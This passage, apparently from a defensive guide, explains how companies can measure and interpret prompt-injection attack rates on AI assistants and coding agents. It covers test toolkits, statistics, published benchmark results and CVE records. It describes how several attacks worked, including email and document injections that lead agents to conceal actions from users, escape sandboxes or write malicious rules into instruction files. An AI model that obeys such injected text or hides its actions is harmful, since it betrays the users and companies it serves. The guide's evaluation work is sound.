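Overall averages are a poor substitute for a company's own test because success rates vary by task. Against Claude Code, 25.2 per cent of the attacks on innocent users succeeded overall, but 56 per cent succeeded in coding tasks and none in research tasks. The researchers tuned the attacks on GPT-5.1 and did not adapt them to the other agents, so an attacker who adapted them could probably succeed more often.

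### pikit and a real coding agent

The testing toolkit pikit separates the wording of an injected instruction, the content that carries it and the defence, so testers can change one and keep the others fixed. It offers 13 kinds of wording, 16 carriers (such as code comments, log files and calendar entries) and nine defences that alter the prompt. Ying and colleagues tested pi, an open-source coding agent, with a model they do not name.

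Most combinations of wording and carrier never succeed, so the researchers selected the nine that had worked best in an earlier screening. They tried each with 35 test cases, which makes 315 runs, and repeated these with every defence. Of 2,835 planned pairs of runs with and without a defence, 2,832 finished. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Defence | Successes without it | Successes with it | Runs |
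|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with examples | 19 | 1 | 315 |
| Stated priority of instructions | 19 | 1 | 315 |
| Marking of untrusted text (spotlighting) | 19 | 3 | 314 |
| Random sequences around the text | 19 | 10 | 314 |
| All nine defences | 170 | 48 | 2,832 |

The headline result is a 71.8 per cent reduction in the attack success rate, from 6.00 to 1.69 per cent. That is about four fewer successful attacks in every 100 runs. A reader who sees only the 71.8 per cent figure might assume that most attacks had worked before.

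The 2,832 pairs are also weaker evidence than they appear. Nearly every defence has the same 19 successes in its baseline, so the researchers seem to have compared all nine defences with a single set of about 315 undefended runs. If those runs came from the screening, some of the nine combinations were selected partly by luck, and their success rate would probably have fallen in a second round even without a defence.

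pikit's record-keeping is worth copying. For every run, it saves the full prompt, the agent's actions, the transcript and the verdict, and it links each defended run to its undefended twin. Its simple detectors are less useful. A search for known phrases found none of the 315 planted texts, and a rule that flags anything over 2,000 characters found 35. That rule raised no false alarms on the researchers' clean samples, but it would flag most of a company's reports.

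### How many runs are enough

Suppose the property manager's assistant ignores the planted instruction in all 60 runs. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

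| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's odds, as in the invented Copilot example. If each delivery succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n deliveries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 100 emails give the attacker a 63 per cent chance. At 4.9 per cent, which the 60 clean runs could not rule out, 20 emails give the same chance.

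Small counts also make defences hard to rank. The two best defences in pikit each allowed one successful attack in 315 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 per cent. Spotlighting allowed three in 314 runs, about 1 per cent, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

### When runs are not independent

These calculations fail if the runs are not independent. A classifier that blocks a message once will usually block it every time, so 60 runs with that message may amount to one observation of the classifier. The same is true of a message that the search never retrieves.

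Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, which is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of runs per message and r is the correlation between runs of the same message. With six messages, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 runs count as about 11 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 4.9 to about 24 per cent. Testers can't estimate the correlation from runs that all failed, so it is safer to write more messages and repeat each one less often. At the same correlation, twenty messages with three runs each would count as 30 independent runs.

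Dependence between attempts also changes the attacker's odds. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that every wording works about once in 100 tries, or that one wording in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who sends one randomly chosen wording 100 times has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63 per cent in the first. If the attacker already knows which wording works, one email is enough.

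Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues compared attackers that made independent attempts with attackers that saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Those that saw the results succeeded more often with the same number of attempts, and the gap widened as the number of attempts grew.

### What automated attackers add to a fixed set

A fixed set of test files measures how an assistant responds to those files. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, call this robustness to a "frozen distribution", which a real attacker has no reason to respect. An automated attacker, usually another language model, instead writes an instruction, observes the result and revises it, as Cato's agents did with Copilot. Several studies compare the two approaches on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks:

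| Study and target model | Fixed text | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Yang, Qwen3-4B | 21.3% | 41.8% |
| *Agent Against Agent*, GPT-4o mini | 23% | 73% |
| *Agent Against Agent*, GPT-5 nano | 2% | 53% |

For each model, the table shows the best of the fixed templates. Zhu and Yang's comparison is cleaner because they averaged their attacker's results over six starting templates instead of counting its best attempt. But their target is a small open model, and they had trained the attacker against it. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker ten attempts on each of only 30 cases and took the fixed-template results from another paper, so part of the gap between their attacker and the fixed templates comes from the extra attempts.

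Damianakis and Psounis also began with a fixed text, which succeeded in 10.4 per cent of scenarios on the open model Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1 per cent on Claude Haiku 5.5. Their automated attacker, AutoPI, goes through a published list of 132 ways to construct an injected instruction, writes an example of each, and reworks the ones that fail. Given hundreds of attempts per scenario, it succeeded in more than 70 per cent of those in AgentDojo. The researchers gave AutoPI the user's task and told it whether each attempt had worked, so they do not present this figure as an estimate of real-world risk.

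They also report coverage, the share of known techniques that worked at least once. A high success rate can come from one technique used repeatedly, and a company that blocks that technique will learn nothing about the others. Testing with a single fixed template can also mislead. One of Zhu and Yang's templates succeeded in half of the Slack tasks and none of the banking tasks, so a company that used it to test only its payments assistant would have found no problem.

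In OpenAI's own tests against GPT-5.1, its GPT-Red system found more successful attacks than human testers had on scenarios from a public competition. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. In another trial, GPT-Red was first run against a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then against the real one. It got the agent to cut a price, order an expensive item and underprice it, and cancel another customer's order. Companies could likewise search for attacks on a copy of their assistant, then send only a few harmless messages to the live one.

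The copy needs to run the same model as the live assistant. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks against one model, and when Wallace and colleagues tried them on eight others, the attacks did not always work. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also points to significant barriers to transferring attacks between open-source and frontier models. If an attack developed on a free local model fails on the company's assistant, that is only weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

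The code for AutoPI, DTap, pikit and Wang and colleagues' attacker is public, but GPT-Red is not. These tools produce working attack text, so a company should keep them and their output away from live sources. Starting with a fixed set of test files makes sense because it needs few resources and is easy to repeat. If the files reveal an open path, the company can fix it before trying an automated attacker. If they reveal nothing on a path with serious consequences, an automated attacker is a better next step than running the same files again.

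### Repeating the test after a change

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it, because both the model and the software around it can affect the outcome. Chen and colleagues' attacks on innocent users succeeded in 46.7 per cent of cases against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, 35.6 per cent against the same model in OpenClaw, and 40 per cent against GPT-5.4 in the Agents SDK.

A newer model can be less resistant to injected instructions on some paths. Damianakis and Psounis cite an Anthropic report that early versions of one model, trained to recognise injected instructions in tool results, became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted in.

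The company should repeat the test whenever the model, system instructions, connectors, permissions or approval settings change. Vendors can update hosted assistants without notice, so the company should also test those on a regular schedule. Reusing the old files makes the results comparable, but the testers should add new ones each time, because a vendor may have blocked the exact wording of an old file without fixing the underlying vulnerability, as Microsoft first did with Måløy's.

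Small differences between rounds are weak evidence of a real change. If the assistant follows the planted instruction in four of 60 runs before an update and one of 60 after it, the update may have done nothing. Chance alone would split those five runs at least that unevenly between the two rounds more than a third of the time.

### Writing the finding

A finding should let somebody else repeat the test and decide what to fix. The property manager's might look like this:

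| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path | Email from any outside address, to the enquiries mailbox, to the office assistant, to sending email |
| Configuration | Model and version on the test date; lettings team's permissions; external mail included; approval required for sending |
| Runs | 60 (20 messages, three runs each); assistant retrieved the message in 54 |
| Attacker | Fixed messages, not adapted after failures |
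| Successes | Assistant tried to send the note in four runs, involving three messages; it sent none |
| Consequence | Without the approval prompt, an outsider could send mail as an employee and include anything the assistant can read |
| Control that held | Approval prompt, which the tester declined all four times |

The assistant obeyed in 6.7 per cent of all runs and 7.4 per cent of those in which it retrieved the message. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the first rate would be about 2 to 16 per cent, but it is probably wider because there were only 20 different messages.

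The approval prompt is now the only control known to have stopped this attack, so the finding should go to the person who can turn that prompt off. The company might also let the assistant send messages only to known recipients, which would still protect the company when an employee approves a message without reading it.

If no run had succeeded, the entry should read "no successes in 60 runs with 20 fixed messages", followed by the upper bound and the date of the next test. It would be wrong to conclude "not vulnerable" from that result.

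## Published attack rates and what they tell a buyer

A company that hasn't bought an assistant yet, or has nobody to run 60 tests on it, has to rely on attack rates that other people measured. Published rates for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus run from 0 to 78.6 per cent. The versions differ, but much of the spread comes from how many attempts the attacker had, how the testers counted them, and which harness they used. A harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, is the software that runs a model, gives it tools and passes it the results. The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses.

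### A public competition against 13 models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, held a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. No model resisted every attack. Anthropic proposed the competition, and other suppliers and two government institutes advised on it. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not easily single out one supplier.

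In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools, for instance to shop or manage a calendar. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The published rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. In one example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Text in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal answer and misses the deadline. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged the final answer.

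Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3. They succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. The concealment rule lowers these figures. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its answer passed the judge in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives the 8.5. Opus 4.5's answer passed in only 24 per cent of such cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts, four times its headline rate. All of these actions would harm a company, although an employee might notice and undo the damage when the action was not concealed.

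The rates also include participants' trial runs. Participants could try a text as often as they liked and submit it for judging only when it seemed to have worked. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 3.2 per cent of all attempts.

Another measure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attacker succeeded. This was 13 out of 37 (35 per cent) for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

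The 0.5 per cent figure is the success rate of attempts while attackers were searching for a text that worked. A buyer can't use it as the chance that an injected email will work, because an attacker can reuse a text that has succeeded. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude or GPT model that each had originally beaten, at least half worked again.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Gray Swan also had suppliers switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models. The upper bound is fair for a stranger who writes one email without practice, but not for one who uses a text they have already tested.

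Attacks succeeded most often in tool use, at 4.82 per cent of attempts, followed by computer use at 3.13 and coding at 2.51. The lower coding rate is weak evidence that coding agents are safer, because the coding scenarios used transcripts of real sessions, which the researchers suspect resembled the models' safety training more closely than the simulated tools did. The order also varied by model. Computer use was the most vulnerable setting for both Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 16.2 per cent, and Opus 4.5, at 1.1 per cent.

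A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack rates was weak and not statistically significant.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, helped analyse the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help users learn the risks of the models they might adopt. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use. The large gaps between models probably reflect real differences, since most models faced a similar number of attackers, but the percentages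 apply only to the competition.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them unchanged on all 13 models and two more. Of these attacks, 53 per cent worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5 per cent on Opus 4.5.

Whether an attack worked on other models depended mostly on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant a company uses would therefore do better to develop attacks on the model that is most resistant to them.

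This asymmetry also makes strong models look slightly more resistant to attack in the rerun than they are. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5, while 344 came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the attacks only needed to work against weaker models to be included.

One family of 63 near-identical attacks, all written by one participant, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, so the competition's results reflect the work of a few dozen skilled people more than that of all 464 participants.

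The rerun means that a buyer can learn little about a supplier's cheaper models from a low attack rate for its best one. If a product uses a smaller model for some of its work, the buyer needs a rate for that model too.

### Codex and Claude Code on 30 cases

The competition tested models in Gray Swan's own scenarios, but a company choosing a coding agent would rather see results for the finished products. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on default settings, in 30 cases with injected content in emails, files and web pages. The attack succeeded in 23.3 per cent of cases on Codex and 16.7 per cent on Claude Code.

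Attacks succeeded in seven cases against Codex and five against Claude Code. If each case ran once, which fits the published percentages, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 12 to 41 per cent for Codex and 7 to 34 per cent for Claude Code. If the two products were equally vulnerable, 12 successes would still split at least this unevenly about three times in four, so these cases do not establish which product is safer. Claude Code also completed only 11 of the 30 users' tasks, while Codex completed 21, and an agent that gives up early has fewer opportunities to do harm.

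A larger part of the same benchmark does show a difference between Codex and Claude Code. It tests whether outside content can get an agent to write a malicious rule into its own instruction file or install a malicious skill (a reusable package of instructions), either of which would also affect later sessions. The attack succeeded in 65.0 per cent of 60 cases on Codex and 26.7 per cent of 60 cases on Claude Code, and the intervals do not overlap.

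Even this result compares two combinations of model and harness. Li and colleagues also ran both models in OpenClaw, the open-source assistant involved in the Cline incident, and in SeClaw, an assistant designed for security. The table combines their results for instruction files and skills, with 60 cases per row.

| Model | Harness | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenClaw | 46.7% | 61.7% |
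| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SeClaw | 3.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | SeClaw | 3.3% | 35.0% |

The two models have fairly similar attack rates in OpenClaw and identical rates in SeClaw, but very different rates in their own suppliers' products. A rate for "GPT-5.4" without the name of the harness could therefore be almost anything between 3 and 65 per cent on these cases. SeClaw had low attack rates, but it also completed fewer of the users' tasks.

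The benchmark also provides a rough check on how reliable single runs are. Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw. When they reran that model in OpenClaw on the finished set, 81.3 per cent of the attacks on persistent files and skills succeeded, so nearly one in five failed the second time. Nobody adapted the attacks to Codex or Claude Code, though doing so would probably have cost little, because the pipeline produced working attacks for less than 10 US cents each.

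### Figures from the suppliers

Suppliers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards contain the most detailed figures on injected content. Anthropic reports that the largest agent safety gains in Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, were in resistance to prompt injection across coding, computer use and browsing.

The figures in the table come from Anthropic's cards and related Gray Swan tests, as several outlets report them.

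| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding with terminal tools, safeguards off | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
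| Opus 4.8 | Same | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, safeguards off | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Same, safeguards on | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 5 | General benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 rows are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The 4.7 per cent attack success rate for one attempt is nine times the model's rate in the public competition, although both tests came from Gray Swan. The rate is probably higher because this benchmark started with attacks already known to be strong, while the competition counted every failed experiment.

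SuperAlign reports that none of 200 coding attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded, while VentureBeat reports that 7 per cent succeeded on the first attempt against Opus 4.8. Weaker resistance in the newer model, a harder test or a stronger attacker could each explain the increase, and a buyer can't tell which from these two figures. VentureBeat also reports that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31 per cent of the time before its safeguards engaged.

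The general benchmark at least lets a buyer compare models on the same test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results for rivals, with 15 attempts each. Attacks succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another supplier, in 16.5 per cent of cases, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 per cent, about the same as for GPT-5.5.

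These figures for OpenAI's models therefore come from a competitor. OpenAI's own cards have been less useful on this point. In March 2026, VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card had no figures for how often attacks succeed when the attacker keeps trying.

According to TechFeed, Anthropic built the benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks with Gray Swan and the UK and US institutes, and it replaced one on which Claude models had little room left to improve. Gray Swan also gives each supplier the competition attacks that worked on that supplier's models, so that the supplier can make them more resistant. This is sensible, but if the benchmark contains similar attacks, a good score may overstate how well a model will handle new ones.

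Opus 5 also had no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive compared with the figures for Opus 4.8. However, the test used Anthropic's own software, which has protections that another company's browser agent may lack even if it uses the same model. Attackers could also still succeed in about 2 per cent of similar scenarios, because a sample of 129 is too small to rule that out.

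In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported successes as a share of all attacks. That rate doesn't show how many environments the attacker compromised at least once.

### Beam and an attacker trained on Claude

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually open about the weaknesses of its own comparisons. Beam is a model whose weights anyone can download. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to test it with Shade, an automated attacker, in 85 situations drawn from real sessions with coding agents and personal assistants, with up to 200 attempts in each. Individual attempts seldom succeeded, but with repeated attempts Shade could find a working attack in most situations.

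In the report, Reflection advises caution in comparing models, for two reasons. Gray Swan recorded the sessions with one model and then replayed them on another up to the point of injection, which can make the second model behave in unexpected ways. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker against Claude models.

Without a second attacker trained against Beam, nobody can tell the size or direction of the error in Beam's attack rate. The rate may make Beam look safer than it is, because the attacker learned Claude's weaknesses and not Beam's. But in the public competition, attacks that beat Claude also worked well on almost everything else, so an attacker trained on a resistant model could also be effective against a weaker one.

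Reflection's own tests are limited in a different way, because they used one fixed attack message for every model, in Reflection's harness, Mirror. Beam followed the message in 3.1 per cent of episodes on one benchmark and 3.6 per cent on another. Meta's Muse Glimmer followed it in 3.0 and 17.0 per cent, so a buyer who saw only the first benchmark would have considered the two models about equal. Only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no successful attacks on either benchmark. Reflection points out that this result covers only these episodes and this message, and that the tests do not measure how the models handle attackers who adapt.

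The harness also affected the results here. Adding a short policy to Mirror's instructions cut the rate for one model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4 to 1.1 per cent on the first benchmark. A customer who runs the same model without that policy gets the higher rate.

### From 11 to 81 per cent

A January 2025 test by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, is one of the oldest measurements of how much adapting attacks to a particular model raises their success rate, and it is also the clearest. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which ran an agent based on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. Red-teamers from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and measuring them on others they had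 set aside. The success rate rose to 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments.

The model, the harness and the type of task stayed the same while the attack changed, so this design avoids a problem in many later comparisons. The old 11 per cent accurately measured the success rate of an attacker who used somebody else's text.

The institute also broke the results down by task. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57 per cent after one attempt and 80 per cent after 25. If every attempt at every task had had a 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was easy and dangerous. For a buyer, the success rate for a dangerous task like this may matter more than the average.

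Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the fixed attacks are both long out of date. Li and colleagues found that no more than 1 per cent of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. On their own new cases, more than 60 per cent of attacks succeeded against the same two models in OpenClaw. A low AgentDojo score for a current model mostly reflects that it has learned to recognise old attacks. Automated attackers now do much of the work that the institutes' staff did by hand, as AutoPI did on the same AgentDojo tasks.

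Official interest has grown since then. NIST cited the institute's research on agent hijacking in a January 2026 Federal Register notice. Gray Swan now repeats its public competition every few months with newer models, and Reflection says a further round, with a large prize, targets production harnesses. Results from that round should better reflect the products customers buy.

### What to ask before buying

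Suppose one supplier quotes an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent for a single attempt and another quotes 7 per cent. A buyer would naturally prefer the first, but Claude Opus 4.8 produced both figures. The answers to five questions make such numbers usable:

1. **Which harness did the testers use?** The answer should name a product and version. If the testers connected the model to software of their own, the rate describes a product that nobody sells.
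2. **Which safeguards were on?** The buyer needs to know whether those safeguards are included in the licence, whether they are on by default, and whether they cover every feature. Rates with and without them show how much depends on a setting that an administrator could change.
3. **How many attempts did the attacker have, and what counted as one?** A single-attempt rate suits an attacker with one chance. For a mailbox that anyone can write to, the buyer should ask for the rate after 100 attempts or more, and for the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded.
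4. **Did the attacker adapt to this model?** A good answer says whether the attacker saw the results of its attempts, and which models it had trained on. If the testers used a fixed set of attacks, the buyer should ask how old it is and whether the supplier has trained the model on it.
5. **Does the tested configuration match the one on offer?** The buyer can compare the model version, reasoning setting, connectors, permissions and approval mode with its own plans. A rate for a coding agent in a locked-down terminal is no help to a company that wants an assistant to read email and operate a browser.

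The property manager with the public enquiries mailbox would probably find no published test that matches its setup, but the answers would still help it choose which products to try. It can ask for a trial licence, connect a test mailbox and plant its own files before it signs a contract, when the supplier has the most reason to explain the results.

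## The CVE system: what vulnerability management records and misses

Most security teams have more experience with CVE records than with attack success rates. A CVE record describes a known flaw, using fields that a scanner can read. These usually include the affected versions, a severity score from 0 to 10 (CVSS) and a weakness class from a shared list (CWE).

Flaws in AI assistants get CVE numbers too, but the usual cycle of matching, repair and verification often doesn't work for them. The table shows what happened at each stage in four cases.

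| | EchoLeak | ReLeak's Bing and document routes | ChatMate | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-124115, CVE-2026-124132 | CVE-2026-32193 | CVE-2026-22708 |
| Affected version | A dash | Not public at disclosure | Azure Kubernetes Service before 2026-02-13.5 | Cursor before 2.3 |
| CVSS score | 9.3 | Not public at disclosure | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| What a scanner can find | Nothing useful | Nothing | The Kubernetes service, but not Copilot | Old copies of Cursor |
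| Who repairs it | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, for Copilot | The customer, by updating |
| How a customer verifies the repair | By repeating the attack | By repeating the attack | By repeating the attack | By checking the version |

### EchoLeak: a severe flaw with no version

Cloud providers used to disclose flaws they had repaired on their own servers only if customers had to act. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. It cited a new CVE Program rule that a supplier should assign a number if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone else has to act on it or assess the risk.

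EchoLeak, the attack that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through an email, got its CVE number under this policy. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft explains that customers don't need to do anything and that the CVE exists for transparency. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) displays the record with a tag marking Copilot as an exclusively hosted service and only a dash in the version field.

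Tools built around version numbers handle that dash badly. PT Security's *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) advises customers to make sure Copilot is "updated to the version released in May 2025 or later". Customers can't follow this advice, because Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its servers and there is no such version to install.

Prioritisation scores have a similar problem. EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. About eight months after EchoLeak's publication, exploitDog showed an EPSS value of 0.65 per cent. By November 2026, GCVE showed 7.17 per cent, higher than for about 94 per cent of all scored flaws. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May 2025, so the increase can't mean that customers had become more exposed to it. A company that sorts its work by EPSS should first filter out hosted services, and it can do this with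 Microsoft's column showing whether customers need to act.

### One attack, two severity scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5 (high). Both used CVSS version 3.1, which adds together a value for how easy the flaw is to exploit and a value for its impact. If the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component into other systems, the formula calculates the impact differently and multiplies the sum by 1.08. It then rounds the result up to one decimal place.

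| | Exploitability | Impact | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3.9 | 4.7 | 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) | 9.3 |
| NVD | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 + 3.6 | 7.5 |

The NVD and Microsoft agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. They disagreed about whether the attack reached beyond Copilot and whether it also let the attacker alter data. Either answer about reach is defensible, because Copilot is one product but the mail and files it reads belong to other products. If Microsoft had differed from the NVD only on reach, its score would have been 8.6.

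The gap is wider for SearchLeak, which Microsoft rated critical even though its CVSS score was only 6.5 (medium), according to The Next Web. The score was lower because the attack requires someone to click a link. But an attacker who can email thousands of employees needs only one of them to click, so a team that ranks flaws by CVSS alone would probably rank SearchLeak too low.

### ReLeak: numbers without records

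When Cato published ReLeak on 3 December 2026, only one of its three flaws, the escape from Copilot's code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501, score 8.6), had a public CVE record. The other two CVE numbers were still "reserved", according to Infosecurity Magazine, meaning Microsoft had set them aside but not published the details. A scanner has nothing to match against a reserved number, and a customer who looks it up learns neither the product nor the severity.

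Reserving a number early is normal. Microsoft reserved EchoLeak's number about two months before publishing the record, which gave it time to finish the fix without alerting attackers. That reason for delaying publication is weaker for ReLeak, because Microsoft had fixed both flaws in November, 18 and 22 days before Cato described them publicly. By then, the press had covered the attacks, but the official database did not describe two of them.

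### ChatMate: a document attack filed under containers

Researchers at the data security company Rubrik developed ChatMate, an attack on Copilot's code sandbox. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes it in general terms. An employee uploads a Word document that contains invisible instructions and asks Copilot for help with it. Copilot follows the instructions and runs the attacker's code. The code gains more privileges inside the sandbox, then uses a flaw in the underlying cloud infrastructure to reach the server. From there it opens a connection through which the attacker can send prompts to the employee's Copilot session and read the answers. HeadTopics reports that in Rubrik's demonstration, the employee saw only a harmless answer about the document.

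The CVE record covers one step of this chain. *CVE-2026-32193* (2026), in the copy published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a path traversal in Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's service for running applications in containers. A path traversal lets a program reach files outside its permitted folder. The record does not mention Copilot, documents or prompts.

This affects who finds out about the flaw. A scanner would report it to a company that runs an old version of the Kubernetes service, even if that company has never used Copilot. It would find no match at a company that uses Copilot but not the Kubernetes service, although ChatMate was demonstrated on Copilot. Copilot customers had nothing to repair, because Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026, two months after Rubrik's report, but they also got no prompt to ask what their employees upload.

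The score describes the same single step. The values in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-32193* (2026) are for a local attacker who already has some privileges, and they include Microsoft's assessment that exploitation is unlikely. Those values are accurate for someone attacking the container software directly. In ChatMate, the outsider started without access or privileges and gained both when Copilot ran the code. Scoring the whole chain as a remote attack that needs an employee to upload a file would give 9.6 instead of 8.8.

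Filing it this way makes sense because the path traversal was the part Microsoft could repair, and other programs could have used it too. A record that described only a malicious document would have been less useful to engineers who maintain containers. But there should also be a second record, or at least a reference, for Copilot's part in the attack.

### Cursor: where scanning works

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent. In its Auto-Run Mode, the agent can run commands without asking, and developers can use an allowlist to limit it to commands they have approved. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) explains how the allowlist failed. Cursor did not check some commands built into the command line, so injected content could get the agent to use them to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read.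 An approved command could then do something the developer had never approved. Help Net Security points out that the allowlist helped the attacker because it approved the altered commands automatically.

Vulnerability management handles this flaw well. The record lists every version before 2.3 as affected. A software inventory can find those versions on developers' laptops, an administrator can update them, and a second scan can confirm the update. Cursor's own software now has to check the commands, so the repair doesn't depend on how the model responds to a text.

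One scan isn't enough, however. A month later, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) described another way to escape Cursor's sandbox, in which an agent following injected content could change settings that Git, the version-control program, later acted on. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5, so a laptop that had passed the January check with version 2.3 needed another update in February.

The score here also depends on the database. The official record gives 7.2 under CVSS version 4.0, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708*, from Croatia's national response team, gives 9.8 under version 3.1. The two versions use different formulas, but the analysts also disagreed about whether the attack is difficult to carry out. A company whose deadlines depend on severity bands should decide which source to follow before scores conflict.

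Scanning works for Cursor and some Microsoft products because customers install them. A flaw in the Copilot app for Android has almost the same title and description as EchoLeak, but GCVE (2026) lists the affected versions, from 1.0 up to but not including 16.0.19815.10000. A company that manages its employees' phones can check them for those versions.

### What gets no record

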